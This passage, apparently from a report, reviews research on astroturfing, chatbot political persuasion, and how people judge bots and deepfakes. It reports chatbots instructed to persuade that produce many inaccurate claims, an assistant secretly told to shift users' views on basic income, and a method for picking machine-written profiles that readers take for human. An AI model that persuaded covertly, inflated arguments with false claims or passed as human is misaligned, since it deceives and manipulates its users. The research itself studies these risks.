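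Zerback and Töpfl also tried to protect readers with inoculation, a warning that helps people resist a message they have not yet seen. Of the three kinds they tried, only the one that rebutted the same arguments the forged comments later made worked, and its effect soon faded.

This suggests that a general awareness of astroturfing may not be enough. A person may know that fake commenters exist and still not know whether the four people under this article are among them, and their comments have already given her an impression of what people think. The successful warning was more specific, but whoever wrote it had to know in advance which arguments the comments would make.

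Results from public relations are a little more hopeful. In an online experiment with 534 people, Boman (2023, *Protecting Against Disinformation*) found that warning people before an astroturf attack worked better than not responding, which is the common advice to organisations. But doing nothing is easy to improve on, and an organisation that expects a particular attack can prepare for it, which readers can rarely do.

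### When facts are the tactic

The largest study of political persuasion by chatbots suggests that they persuade in a quite different style from the emotional one many people expect of propaganda. Some philosophical definitions of propaganda include emotion, and when Jose's team asked language models for propaganda, the models produced plenty of fear and flag-waving.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

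The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Some came from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and the simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. The evidence strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest strategy. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simplest strategy, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

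To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Strategies that produced more of these claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other features of evidence-filled answers, such as their length or air of expertise, may account for part of the effect.

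Accuracy suffered. Overall, 81% of the claims rated as accurate, which is respectable. But for one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the evidence strategy and 78% under the others. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
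| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 4.7 | 15.5 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. The most persuasive combination produced about seven times as many inaccurate claims, but also over three times as many accurate ones.

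The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. If so, correcting every error might leave much of the persuasive effect in place, and judging whether the claims are true would miss most of what changed people's minds.

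An evidence-filled answer doesn't trigger a reader's persuasion knowledge because honest experts also inform people. She may recognise a tactic when a speaker exploits her fear, but when a speaker gives her figures on hospital waiting times, she sees someone being helpful. Learning to distrust dense evidence might help her catch some propaganda, but it would also make her distrust good doctors and careful journalists.

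Checking the claims doesn't help her either, at least not during the conversation. At three minutes each, 22 claims would take over an hour to check. She will probably check two or three, and most of them will be right, which may well make her trust the rest.

Ordinary persuasion should change people's minds by giving them facts, as long as the facts are accurate and reasonably representative. But the models in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers assigned from a politically balanced list. A model that can find twenty points for a rent cap could presumably find twenty against it, so the length of its list is poor evidence about which side is right, however good the individual points are. An advocate's favourable study deserves less weight than a neutral reviewer's for much the same reason.

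*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides direct evidence that people don't fully work out the purpose for themselves. The chatbot used the evidence strategy, and nearly all participants knew they were talking to an AI, but disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions still roughly halved its effect.

### A hidden aim in everyday use

Hackenburg's participants had agreed to discuss a political issue, but a chatbot with a secret political aim has to find a way to bring up politics with people who are using it for something else, such as planning a holiday. Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant to test how well this works. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who first used the assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version told to argue against each person's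 existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or AI.

The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely detectable. At the end of the study, some of the people who had used the unmodified assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

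Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the campaign moved even the people who received its arguments by only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be much weaker than a sustained argument. The assistant typically spent 54 words on basic income when it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

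Users barely noticed the hidden campaign. When asked whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, users exposed to the campaign gave ratings 0.13 standard deviations higher than those who were not. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user from the campaign group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap between the open conversation and a chat about autumn was 1.55 standard deviations, which is equivalent to 86%.

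The 54% figure understates how well people noticed persuasion that reached them, because many participants encountered none. But it may overstate how suspicious ordinary users would be, because participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive information.

Together with the book experiment, the result suggests that a chatbot's owner has to choose between influence and secrecy. Longer, more forceful arguments would probably change more minds but also give users more to notice. It is less clear how far this trade-off extends, because Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, or slant its answers across many subjects at once.

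Even the restrained campaign led users to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still trusted it as much as other users did and sent it about as many messages.

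## What makes people suspect that a claim is manufactured?

Most people who saw the hidden campaigns and paid articles described above suspected nothing. People who do become suspicious usually cite a message's wording or the account that posted it. Experiments show that their suspicion also depends on whether they agree with the message.

### Cues in the wording

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, investigated which features make readers think a person wrote a text. They collected self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and users of a dating site, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on these texts to write new ones. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy made no difference, and neither did telling them after each answer whether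 they were right.

Still, participants agreed with one another about which profiles looked artificial slightly more often than chance, so they must have been using some of the same cues. To find those cues, the researchers asked participants to explain their judgements, had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and used software to measure many other features.

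| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | More common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive passages | AI | AI text |
| Conversational words | A human | Human text |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Human text |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human text |
| First-person pronouns and mentions of family | A human | No clear difference |

The misleading cues probably failed because the models reproduced patterns in their training text. A model trained on text by thousands of hosts who mention their children will mention children about as often as those hosts do. Models also tend to produce likely words, so an unusual combination of words more often comes from a person.

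Readers noticed the useful signs, but the misleading ones cancelled out the benefit. Jakesch and colleagues tried a rule that called a profile AI-generated if at least a third of the people who marked it found it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly.

The researchers then used the cues to deceive readers. They trained programs to predict which profiles people would judge to be human, generated many new profiles and kept the fifth that scored highest. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. In a test with equal numbers of the two kinds, these readers would have been right only 43% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

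Both models are now very old, and a dating profile is not propaganda. But the selection method doesn't depend on a particular model, so a propagandist could use it with a current one. The invented nurse's post in the earlier example has several of the right features, since it begins "I'm a nurse with two kids". An angry tone might also help, because participants in the Georgetown experiment were more likely to think a human had written a post if it was negative.

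### "AI-generated" as a complaint about quality

With the arrival of chatbots since those experiments, readers have begun to describe bad writing as AI-generated. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestselling books on Amazon. A language model classified 38 of them (4.4%) as expressing suspicion that AI had written the book, but on closer reading two did not.

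The other 36 mostly offered weak evidence. Eight relied mainly on the style of the prose, seven on shallow or generic content, and four on poor writing. Another seven gave no evidence. Only seven relied mainly on something more concrete, such as visibly AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

Two of the books that reviewers accused of being AI-written came out in 2018 and 2019, before a language model could have written them. The reviewers were probably right that the writing was formulaic, but they expressed that criticism as a claim about who wrote it. One reviewer of a computer security guide was more careful and suggested that the cause could be AI, poor editing or an author whose first language wasn't English.

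A book's subject also seems to affect how readers explain its faults. Dibia compared reviews that complained strongly about shallow content. When the book was about AI, 13.0% of these reviews also claimed that AI had written the book, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for books on history, gardening and self-help. Readers may have chatbots in mind when a book about chatbots disappoints them. But AI may also have written more of those books, and readers were more suspicious of self-published titles, which no editor had to approve. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it rests on only about 26 accusations.

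The same confusion could easily arise in politics, where honest people often use formulaic language. Someone who copies her union's template into an email to the council will sound generic and repetitive, even though she is a real person expressing her own opinion.

### Which accounts people check

On social media, readers can also look at the account behind a message. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied what readers do when an account makes them suspicious. The study used logs from Botometer, a tool that let anyone look up a Twitter account's score, from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). Elmas removed the lookups made by researchers' and developers' programs, which were most of the total, leaving about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023.

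The logs don't match the pattern one might expect, in which people check new accounts with few followers and usernames that end in a long string of digits.

| | Accounts that people checked | Active accounts in general |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| Share no more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median number of followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median number of tweets | 6,461 | 3,993 |
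| Share with an automatically assigned username | 9.6% | 8.8% |

People seem to respond to what an account does more than to how its profile looks. Accounts were more likely to be active on the day someone first checked them than on other days. Political, cryptocurrency and promotional terms were more common in the tweets and profiles of the accounts people checked, while terms connected with pop music fans were less common, even though fan accounts often post repetitively and in high volume.

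These comparisons don't prove that age, followers or politics make people suspect an account. People can suspect only the accounts they come across, and an established account with many followers appears in more feeds. Elmas also notes that Botometer's users were largely English-speaking and may rarely have come across, for example, fans of Korean pop groups.

After looking up an account, some users left comments saying whether they thought it was human, a bot or a "cyborg", meaning partly automated. In 88% of the comments that called an account human, users relied on identity, typically saying that the account was their own or belonged to someone they knew. People who suspected automation pointed instead to posting rates, repeated content or politics. In 27% of the comments that called an account a cyborg, users mentioned coordination with other accounts. Coordination is better evidence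 of a hidden purpose than anything one account writes, because it suggests that the same people are behind several supposedly independent accounts.

### When many suspicions are better than one

We can learn little about an account from a single check. Of the accounts people checked with Botometer, only 16.5% scored at least 0.8, which users conventionally read as a bot, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less, which they read as human.

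The results differ for accounts that several people suspected. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five different users had checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The difference in suspension rates remained after Elmas controlled for bot scores, followers, political content and several other features.

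Weak judgements can become informative when combined because their random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 6% of people who see a bot's account suspect it, and 4% of people who see a human's account do. One person's suspicion then multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by only 1.5. But if 1,000 people see each account and judge it independently, about 60 will suspect the bot and about 40 will suspect the human. A rule that flags every account with at least 50 suspicions would catch roughly nine bots in ten and wrongly flag about one human in fifteen. Combining the judgements this way raises sensitivity (d′) from about 0.2 for a single viewer to nearly 3.

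Applying such a rule requires knowing how many people saw each account. At the same 4% rate, about 2,000 people would suspect a human's account that had 50,000 viewers. Botometer's logs don't include people who viewed an account without checking it, so a large number of checks may mean only that an account is prominent. This is probably one reason the number of checks had a rank correlation of just 0.05 with the bot score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another is that 85% of the accounts had exactly one check, so the count is the same for most of them.

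The viewers also have to judge independently, and often they don't. The largest group in the logs was the 217 users who checked Elon Musk's account on 5 August 2022. Musk was then in a public legal dispute with Twitter over how many of its accounts were bots, so many of these users may have been curious rather than suspicious. In October 2022, he blamed a "bot attack" when a poll he had posted about Ukraine went against him. Later that month, groups of users checked the same Ukrainian and Russian political accounts. If his remark prompted those checks, the users were closer to repeating his suspicion than to forming their own.

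One episode may also have influenced the overall result. Over four days in January 2023, groups of five to 15 users checked each of 212 accounts, more than a quarter of all the accounts that ever attracted collective suspicion. Most of the 212 had automatically assigned usernames. Elmas interprets the checks as many people hunting bots at once, but acknowledges that some scripts may have remained in the data and that one person may have had several user IDs. A single organised group could therefore account for some of the apparently collective suspicion.

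Combining many people's judgements doesn't remove the errors they share, and may make those errors look more reliable. In Jakesch's experiments, for example, readers of the specially selected profiles judged machine-written text to be human more often than they did human-written text. Asking a thousand more readers would have produced the same wrong ranking with greater confidence.

The bot score is an imperfect check on the crowd's judgments. Botometer was trained on accounts that people had already labelled as bots or humans, partly by hand, so its scores may reflect some popular ideas about what a bot looks like. It also relies on posting patterns that suspicious users notice too. Agreement between the score and the crowd is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated sources. Suspension is a more independent sign, but platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, and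 people who check an account may also report it, which can lead to its suspension.

Even a perfect score would measure only automation, so a troll farm's employees should score as human.

### Suspecting the other side

Political loyalty can lead large groups of people to make the same mistakes. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, asked 656 people to distinguish bots from humans among Twitter profiles with partisan personas. Participants found the conservative profiles more confusing, and Republicans did worse overall. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

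When judging conservative profiles, Republicans leaned toward answering "human" and Democrats toward "bot", so each party's measured accuracy depends partly on the share of bots in the test.

Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, found the same tendency in both parties. In the first of their four studies, Americans rated liberal and conservative replies to tweets on a scale from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). The second used real tweets from 2016. In the third, participants rated whether the thousands of tweets that had called the 2016 or 2020 presidential election fraudulent came from humans or bots, on a scale from 0 (definitely humans) to 100 (definitely bots).

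| Tweets | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, liberal | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Study 1, conservative | 4.39 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, liberal | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Study 2, conservative | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Study 3, supporting Clinton after 2016 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Study 3, supporting Trump after 2020 | 59.3 | 42.6 |

In every row, the party that would disagree with the tweets rated them as more bot-like than the other party did, although the difference for the pro-Clinton tweets was not statistically significant. The studies differ on which party looks more biased. In the first two studies, Democrats rated conservative tweets as much more bot-like than liberal ones, while Republicans rated the two kinds about equally. In the third, the gap was about 14 points among Republicans and only five among Democrats.

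The second study is the most informative because half of its tweets came from accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency and half from ordinary users. Participants rated the Russian tweets 4.26 on average and the ordinary ones 3.29, a difference of nearly one point. A reader's party changed the ratings by only about 0.3 points, and by about as much for Russian tweets as for ordinary ones. Party loyalty therefore seems to have shifted people's ratings overall, but they could still tell the two kinds of tweets apart. With only 16 tweets, though, how well they did so could depend heavily on which tweets the researchers chose.

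Schweitzer and colleagues also treat the Russian tweets as the work of verified bots, but the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to write posts. A participant who answered "definitely a human" may have been right about who wrote a Russian tweet and still have missed its purpose. Participants may have rated these tweets higher because they sensed something manufactured and had no other scale on which to report it.

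Two later studies in *Not our kind of crowd!* (Lüders, Reiss and colleagues, 2025) also found partisan errors. In a survey of 452 Twitter users, people tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents and not to see them as a threat to everyone. In an experiment with 619 people, political leanings explained systematic mistakes in telling bot profiles from human ones. Participants said they wanted to avoid bots, but people with this bias may end up avoiding human opponents and chatting with bots that agree with them.

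These researchers agree that partisanship matters, but they don't settle which side errs more. Yan's team found that Republicans were less accurate, whereas in Schweitzer's studies the larger gap was among Democrats with one set of material and among Republicans with another. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of liberal and conservative bots that are equally hard to recognise, and such sets are difficult to make. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that political bots have mostly targeted conservative networks and causes, so a general expectation that conservative accounts are more often bots may have been partly justified at the time. But nobody can tell from that expectation whether a particular conservative account is a bot.

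### Bias or different expectations?

Partisans can disagree about which accounts are bots even without wishful thinking. The odds that an account is a bot depend partly on how likely a real person would be to write what it posted. Suppose one reader thinks one real user in 20 would defend a certain policy, and another thinks only one in 100 would. If they agree about everything else, the second reader's odds that an account defending it is a bot will be five times as high. People who know few supporters of the other party may honestly underestimate how many there are.

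In Schweitzer's third study, people who felt colder toward the other party also showed more of the bias, but the correlation was only about 0.12. A correlation that weak is compatible with the bias coming from dislike, from ignorance of what opponents believe, or from both. The cause matters because accurate information about how many people hold a view could correct an honest underestimate, but would probably do less for someone who wants her opponents to be bots.

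Other experiments suggest that some people do reason toward the answer they prefer. According to idw, a German science news service, the researcher Wischnewski found that people became suspicious of profiles that looked very automated, but tolerated the automation more readily when they agreed with the account's politics. Participants who had bot-detection software mostly used it to confirm an opinion they had already formed. This is a reason for more caution about the Botometer logs, since people may look up opponents in the hope of a high score and never check allies.

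### "You are a bot" as an insult

*You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) reports that one of Wischnewski's experiments found the partisan bias only among more experienced Twitter users. Wischnewski's team suspected that these users were calling accounts bots to express disagreement, which would mean that some apparent errors in bot detection are not sincere judgments about whether an account is a bot.

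People use the word "bot" loosely. They also apply it to fake profiles and spammers, according to *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*. Kazemi (2019) noted in *The bot scare* that Americans were even accusing each other of being "paid bots", though payment applies to people and not to software.

Assenmacher and colleagues collected 22 million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot", and trained a language model to find the ones that accused another user of being one. Accusations made up an average of 17% of these replies each year before 2017, and 46% from 2017 on.

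To see what accusers meant by "bot", the researchers looked at which words accusers used in similar ways. Up to 2016, these included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, "troll", "idiot" and "moron" became prominent, followed by "Russian" the next year. The accusations also became more abusive, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

The targets of the accusations also changed. In the early years, users often accused accounts that repeatedly posted the same greeting, or companies that answered every complaint with a standard reply. By 2021, political disputes, such as those over vaccines, masks and the US election, accounted for 13 of the 20 largest groups of accusations. In a sample of 1,540 cases in which both users were American, the accuser was usually on the left and the accused on the right. People on the left also accused one another fairly often, which people on the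 right seldom did. These counts don't show which side makes more false accusations.

As the meaning shifted, accusations became less reliable as evidence that an account was automated. The researchers obtained Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused. Accounts accused before 2017 tended to have high scores, but those accused later scored much lower on average. The rank correlation between an account's score and its number of accusers also fell, from 0.23 to 0.08.

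Missing tweets and accounts may make the decline look larger or smaller than it was. In more than a third of the direct accusations, the original tweet or the accused user's account was gone, because someone had deleted it or the platform had removed it. If Twitter was more likely to remove bots than human accounts, the surviving accounts would make the accusers look less accurate than they were.

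Someone who persuades bystanders that an opponent is a bot may not have to answer the opponent's argument, even if the accusation is false. Similarly, a politician may avoid the consequences of a damaging recording by calling it fake. In Schweitzer's fourth study, participants read a tweet praising a politician from the party they opposed. Those told that a bot posted it rated their trust in its message at 1.72 out of 7, compared with 3.02 among those told that a human did. The first group had also seen several identical copies of the tweet, which gave them another reason to distrust it, so the label alone may have a smaller effect.

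## What does it cost to suspect genuine claims?

Wrongly calling an honest post fake harms its author, and it can also help people who want genuine evidence ignored. The amount of harm depends first on how often the suspicion is wrong.

### How often an accusation is wrong

The Georgetown participants scored 58.6% on pairs of posts, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.307. That is enough to estimate how reliable a reader of the same ability would be when she calls a single post AI-generated.

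A reader who favors neither answer draws her dividing line halfway between the typical human post and the typical AI post. She then catches Φ(0.307 ÷ 2) = 56.1% of the AI posts, where Φ reverses z, turning a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. By symmetry, she also wrongly flags 43.9% of the human posts. The share of her flagged posts that are human depends on the base rate, the proportion of all posts that are AI-written.

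| Out of 1,000 posts | If 100 are AI-generated | If 500 are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts she flags | 56 | 281 |
| Human posts she flags | 395 | 219 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 12% | 56% |

If one post in ten is AI-generated, about seven of every eight posts she flags were written by humans. Her flag multiplies the odds that a post is AI-generated by 56.1 ÷ 43.9, or 1.28, whatever the base rate. When those odds start at 1 to 9, a flagged post is still more likely to be human. If she cared only about accuracy, she would do better to call every post human, which would make her right 90% of the time, compared with 56% if she uses her judgement.

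The calculation assumes that she goes by the text alone, that both kinds of post vary equally around their averages, and that she doesn't lean toward either answer. The last assumption is often untrue. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. They called about 22% of the human posts AI and were unsure about the rest. If one post in ten were AI-altered, those rates would mean that 18% of the posts they called AI really were.

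Most of that improvement comes from readers telling AI posts from human ones more accurately on this material, and little comes from caution. A reader with the Georgetown d′ who flagged only 22% of human posts would still be right in just 14% of her accusations. Her caution would reduce the number of human authors she accused from 395 to about 200, but it would also raise the number of AI posts she missed from 44 to 67 out of 100. Readers who made accusations only when certain would still accuse some human authors. The LinkedIn participants called 5.1% of the human posts "definitely AI", which would be 46 of the 900 human authors here.

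### Crying fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone who wants to escape blame can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether it helps politicians to falsely claim that a real scandal is fake. Its five experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 and included 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched the video and others read a transcript. In four of the experiments, the researchers then presented the politician as either staying silent or falsely claiming that the story was fake. They wrote these false claims themselves, modelling them on things that other politicians had said.

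The claims came in two versions. In one, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, much as Syria's president Bashar al-Assad had dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying that "you can forge anything these days". In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. The researchers asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

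| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | Support up 0.17 standard deviations | No significant gain in either experiment |
| Opponents are behind it | Support up 0.21 standard deviations | No significant gain in 2021, up 0.14 in 2022 |

The gains for text are large, given that they come from a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the scandal and no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a false claim in reply, 32% to 34% said so. Even supporters of the other party softened, though typically only from strong disagreement to disagreement.

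It is less clear that the false claims deceived people. In three of the experiments, they had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the fifth experiment they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some participants may have backed the politician for fighting the media, without deciding what was true.

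It is also uncertain how much of the dividend has to do with fakery. The remaining experiment compared the claim that nobody can know what is true with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. Politicians were denying things long before deepfakes, so this result leaves open whether fear of AI has made lying more useful to them.

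The video results were reassuring, but the last of these experiments took place in the month ChatGPT appeared. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a later video experiment, run in early 2024 with 182 participants in Germany who had no prior knowledge of the scandal. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, presented with the allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake.

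| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Apology | False deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

So a false claim can make people doubt a genuine video. But the study doesn't overturn the earlier result, because it had no group in which the politician said nothing. An apology confirms that the speaker was drunk, so a large part of the difference in leadership ratings may come from confessing, which could lower a politician's rating. The researchers' own analysis is consistent with this, since greater doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The participants, mostly students, also had no vote in Texas or Connecticut and little reason to care.

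A false claim did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence in either set of experiments, or compared with an apology in the German set. Schiff and colleagues did find less trust after a false claim than after an apology, but an apology confirms that the reporting was right, so it may have raised trust. The effect of a single statement is also weak evidence of what years of such statements might do.

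People sometimes dismiss a real video as fake even when no politician has told them it is. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. People make the same partisan error about bots, except that there it discredits an opponent instead of protecting an ally.

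In court, a claim that evidence is fake can help the accused even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses international criminal trials, where a commander confronted with a recording of an unlawful order may say that someone cloned his voice. The prosecution may then have to spend time and money proving that the recording is authentic, and the person who filmed it may be dead, in hiding or unknown.

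### A failed denial in Sudan

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. That summer, a recording leaked in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others spoke disparagingly about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol posted a joint statement on X saying that his enemies had made the recording with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that investigations showed the recording was authentic.

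Mohamed read 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% accepted it.

| Reason for rejecting Ardol's claim | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| AI could not have made the recording | 35.2% |
| He should answer for what he said | 23.4% |
| He is known to be untrustworthy | 16.4% |
| His claim doesn't fit the facts or his past statements | 7.0% |
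| He is too unimportant for anyone to fake | 5.5% |
| Mockery of the statement's official language | 3.9% |
| Other | 8.6% |

The most common reason was a sensible judgement about origin. Commenters pointed out that the speakers talked over one another and used local slang and private jokes, which they thought AI couldn't produce in 2023. That argument won't hold for long, because it depends on what AI can't yet do. The remark about his unimportance is rude but also reasonable evidence, because people seldom put in the effort to make a good fake about someone who doesn't matter.

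The commenters based much of the rest of their judgment on reputation, which helped them reach the right answer here. But a disliked politician may one day be the victim of an actual fake, and the same commenters would presumably disbelieve him too.

Reactions to a real-world deepfake support this worry. In March 2024, the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould shared a voice recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Of 106 top comments, 82.1% expressed distrust, but signs of AI made up only 10.3% of the reasons, while distrust of Gould made up 37%. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording but rejected Gould's account of it. One of them argued that the army was right to take over the buildings because the other side would otherwise bomb them. Mohamed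 counts such comments as distrustful, although the people who wrote them believed the recording was real.

People in the same country can also accept the claim that a recording is fake when they want it to be true. Early in the war, army supporters spread the rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead, and dismissed his later appearances as AI, a lookalike or even a robot. Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Only 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Ardol had few friends to believe him, but many Sudanese wanted to believe the rumour about Hemedti because they saw his death as a deserved punishment or hoped it would end the war.

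Political alignment fits all three cases better than skill at spotting AI does. But the evidence is rough, because people who comment differ from people who only read, X chooses who sees a post, and nobody asked the commenters why they believed what they did. A stronger test would show the same genuine recording to randomly chosen people and vary only whom it embarrassed.

### Does suspicion lower confidence in elections?

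Widespread suspicion could harm elections even if no liar gains from it. *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Labarre and Christoffersen, 2026) analysed two surveys, of 1,003 and 1,059 American adults, conducted during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both, the more often people reported seeing campaign material they suspected was synthetic, the less confidence they tended to have in the election.

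The surveys can't show that AI content destroys confidence, because both measured exposure and confidence at the same time. The influence could run the other way, since someone who already thinks the election is rigged may see fakes everywhere. A third factor could also produce both answers, as when a person who distrusts institutions in general doubts both the count and the campaign videos. Finding the pattern twice makes it unlikely to be a fluke, but doesn't show what causes it.

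The surveys also measured "exposure" by what respondents suspected, which is a poor guide to what they had seen. The unbiased reader in the earlier calculation would flag 44% of the posts in a feed with no AI and 46% in a feed where AI had written a fifth of them. Readers with different leanings would differ by far more than two percentage points on the same feed. If people judge campaign material about as poorly, the surveys mainly compare more suspicious people with less suspicious ones.

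Researchers could test whether suspicion itself lowers confidence by randomly assigning some people to read about fakes in a campaign and others to read about something else, then asking both groups how much confidence they have in the election. Following the same people over several months would at least show whether suspicion or confidence changed first.

### Which mistake is worse?

Believing a manufactured claim can do serious harm. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fabricated material implicating an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos damaged people's attitudes toward the politician and their willingness to vote for them, whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. Text-only fakes did no substantial damage. Fact-checks reduced the harm. In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *Deepfake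 videos degrade political reputations*, the damage to American and Dutch politicians had mostly faded within a week, but a video released just before a vote could still hurt a candidate.

Comparing this with the results of Schiff and colleagues suggests that the balance between wrongly doubting a claim and wrongly believing it depends on the medium. False denials worked best against text, so readers of a written report have more reason to worry about letting a guilty politician off. Viewers of an unfamiliar clip have more reason to worry about condemning an innocent one, because a fabricated scandal did its damage on video. This second conclusion is less certain, since the German experiment suggests that genuine video is becoming easier to dismiss.

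Whether it is better to dismiss a post also depends on how likely it is to be manufactured and how harmful each mistake would be. If believing a manufactured post does harm B, dismissing a genuine one does harm D, and the chance that the post is manufactured is p, then dismissing it is better only when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × D. At p = 12%, believing a manufactured post would have to be about seven times as harmful as dismissing a genuine one. At p = 56%, dismissal is better even if believing is the slightly less harmful mistake. Some media-literacy lessons amount to general advice to be more suspicious, which takes no account of either the probability or the relative harm.

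Sometimes the ratio is that high. If a supposed candidate calls a voter and asks for her card number, she loses little by hanging up even if the call is genuine, and the candidate can raise money elsewhere. For footage of soldiers beating prisoners, the ratio may well be reversed. Wrongly dismissing the footage mostly harms the prisoners, and the viewer may never learn of the mistake.

Readers can also check a claim before they believe or dismiss it. A council member who isn't sure about the nurse can look up the electricity prices in a few minutes without accusing anyone. If he dismisses her as a bot, she can't prove she's a person by writing another post.

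## Do labels and disclosures help people judge?

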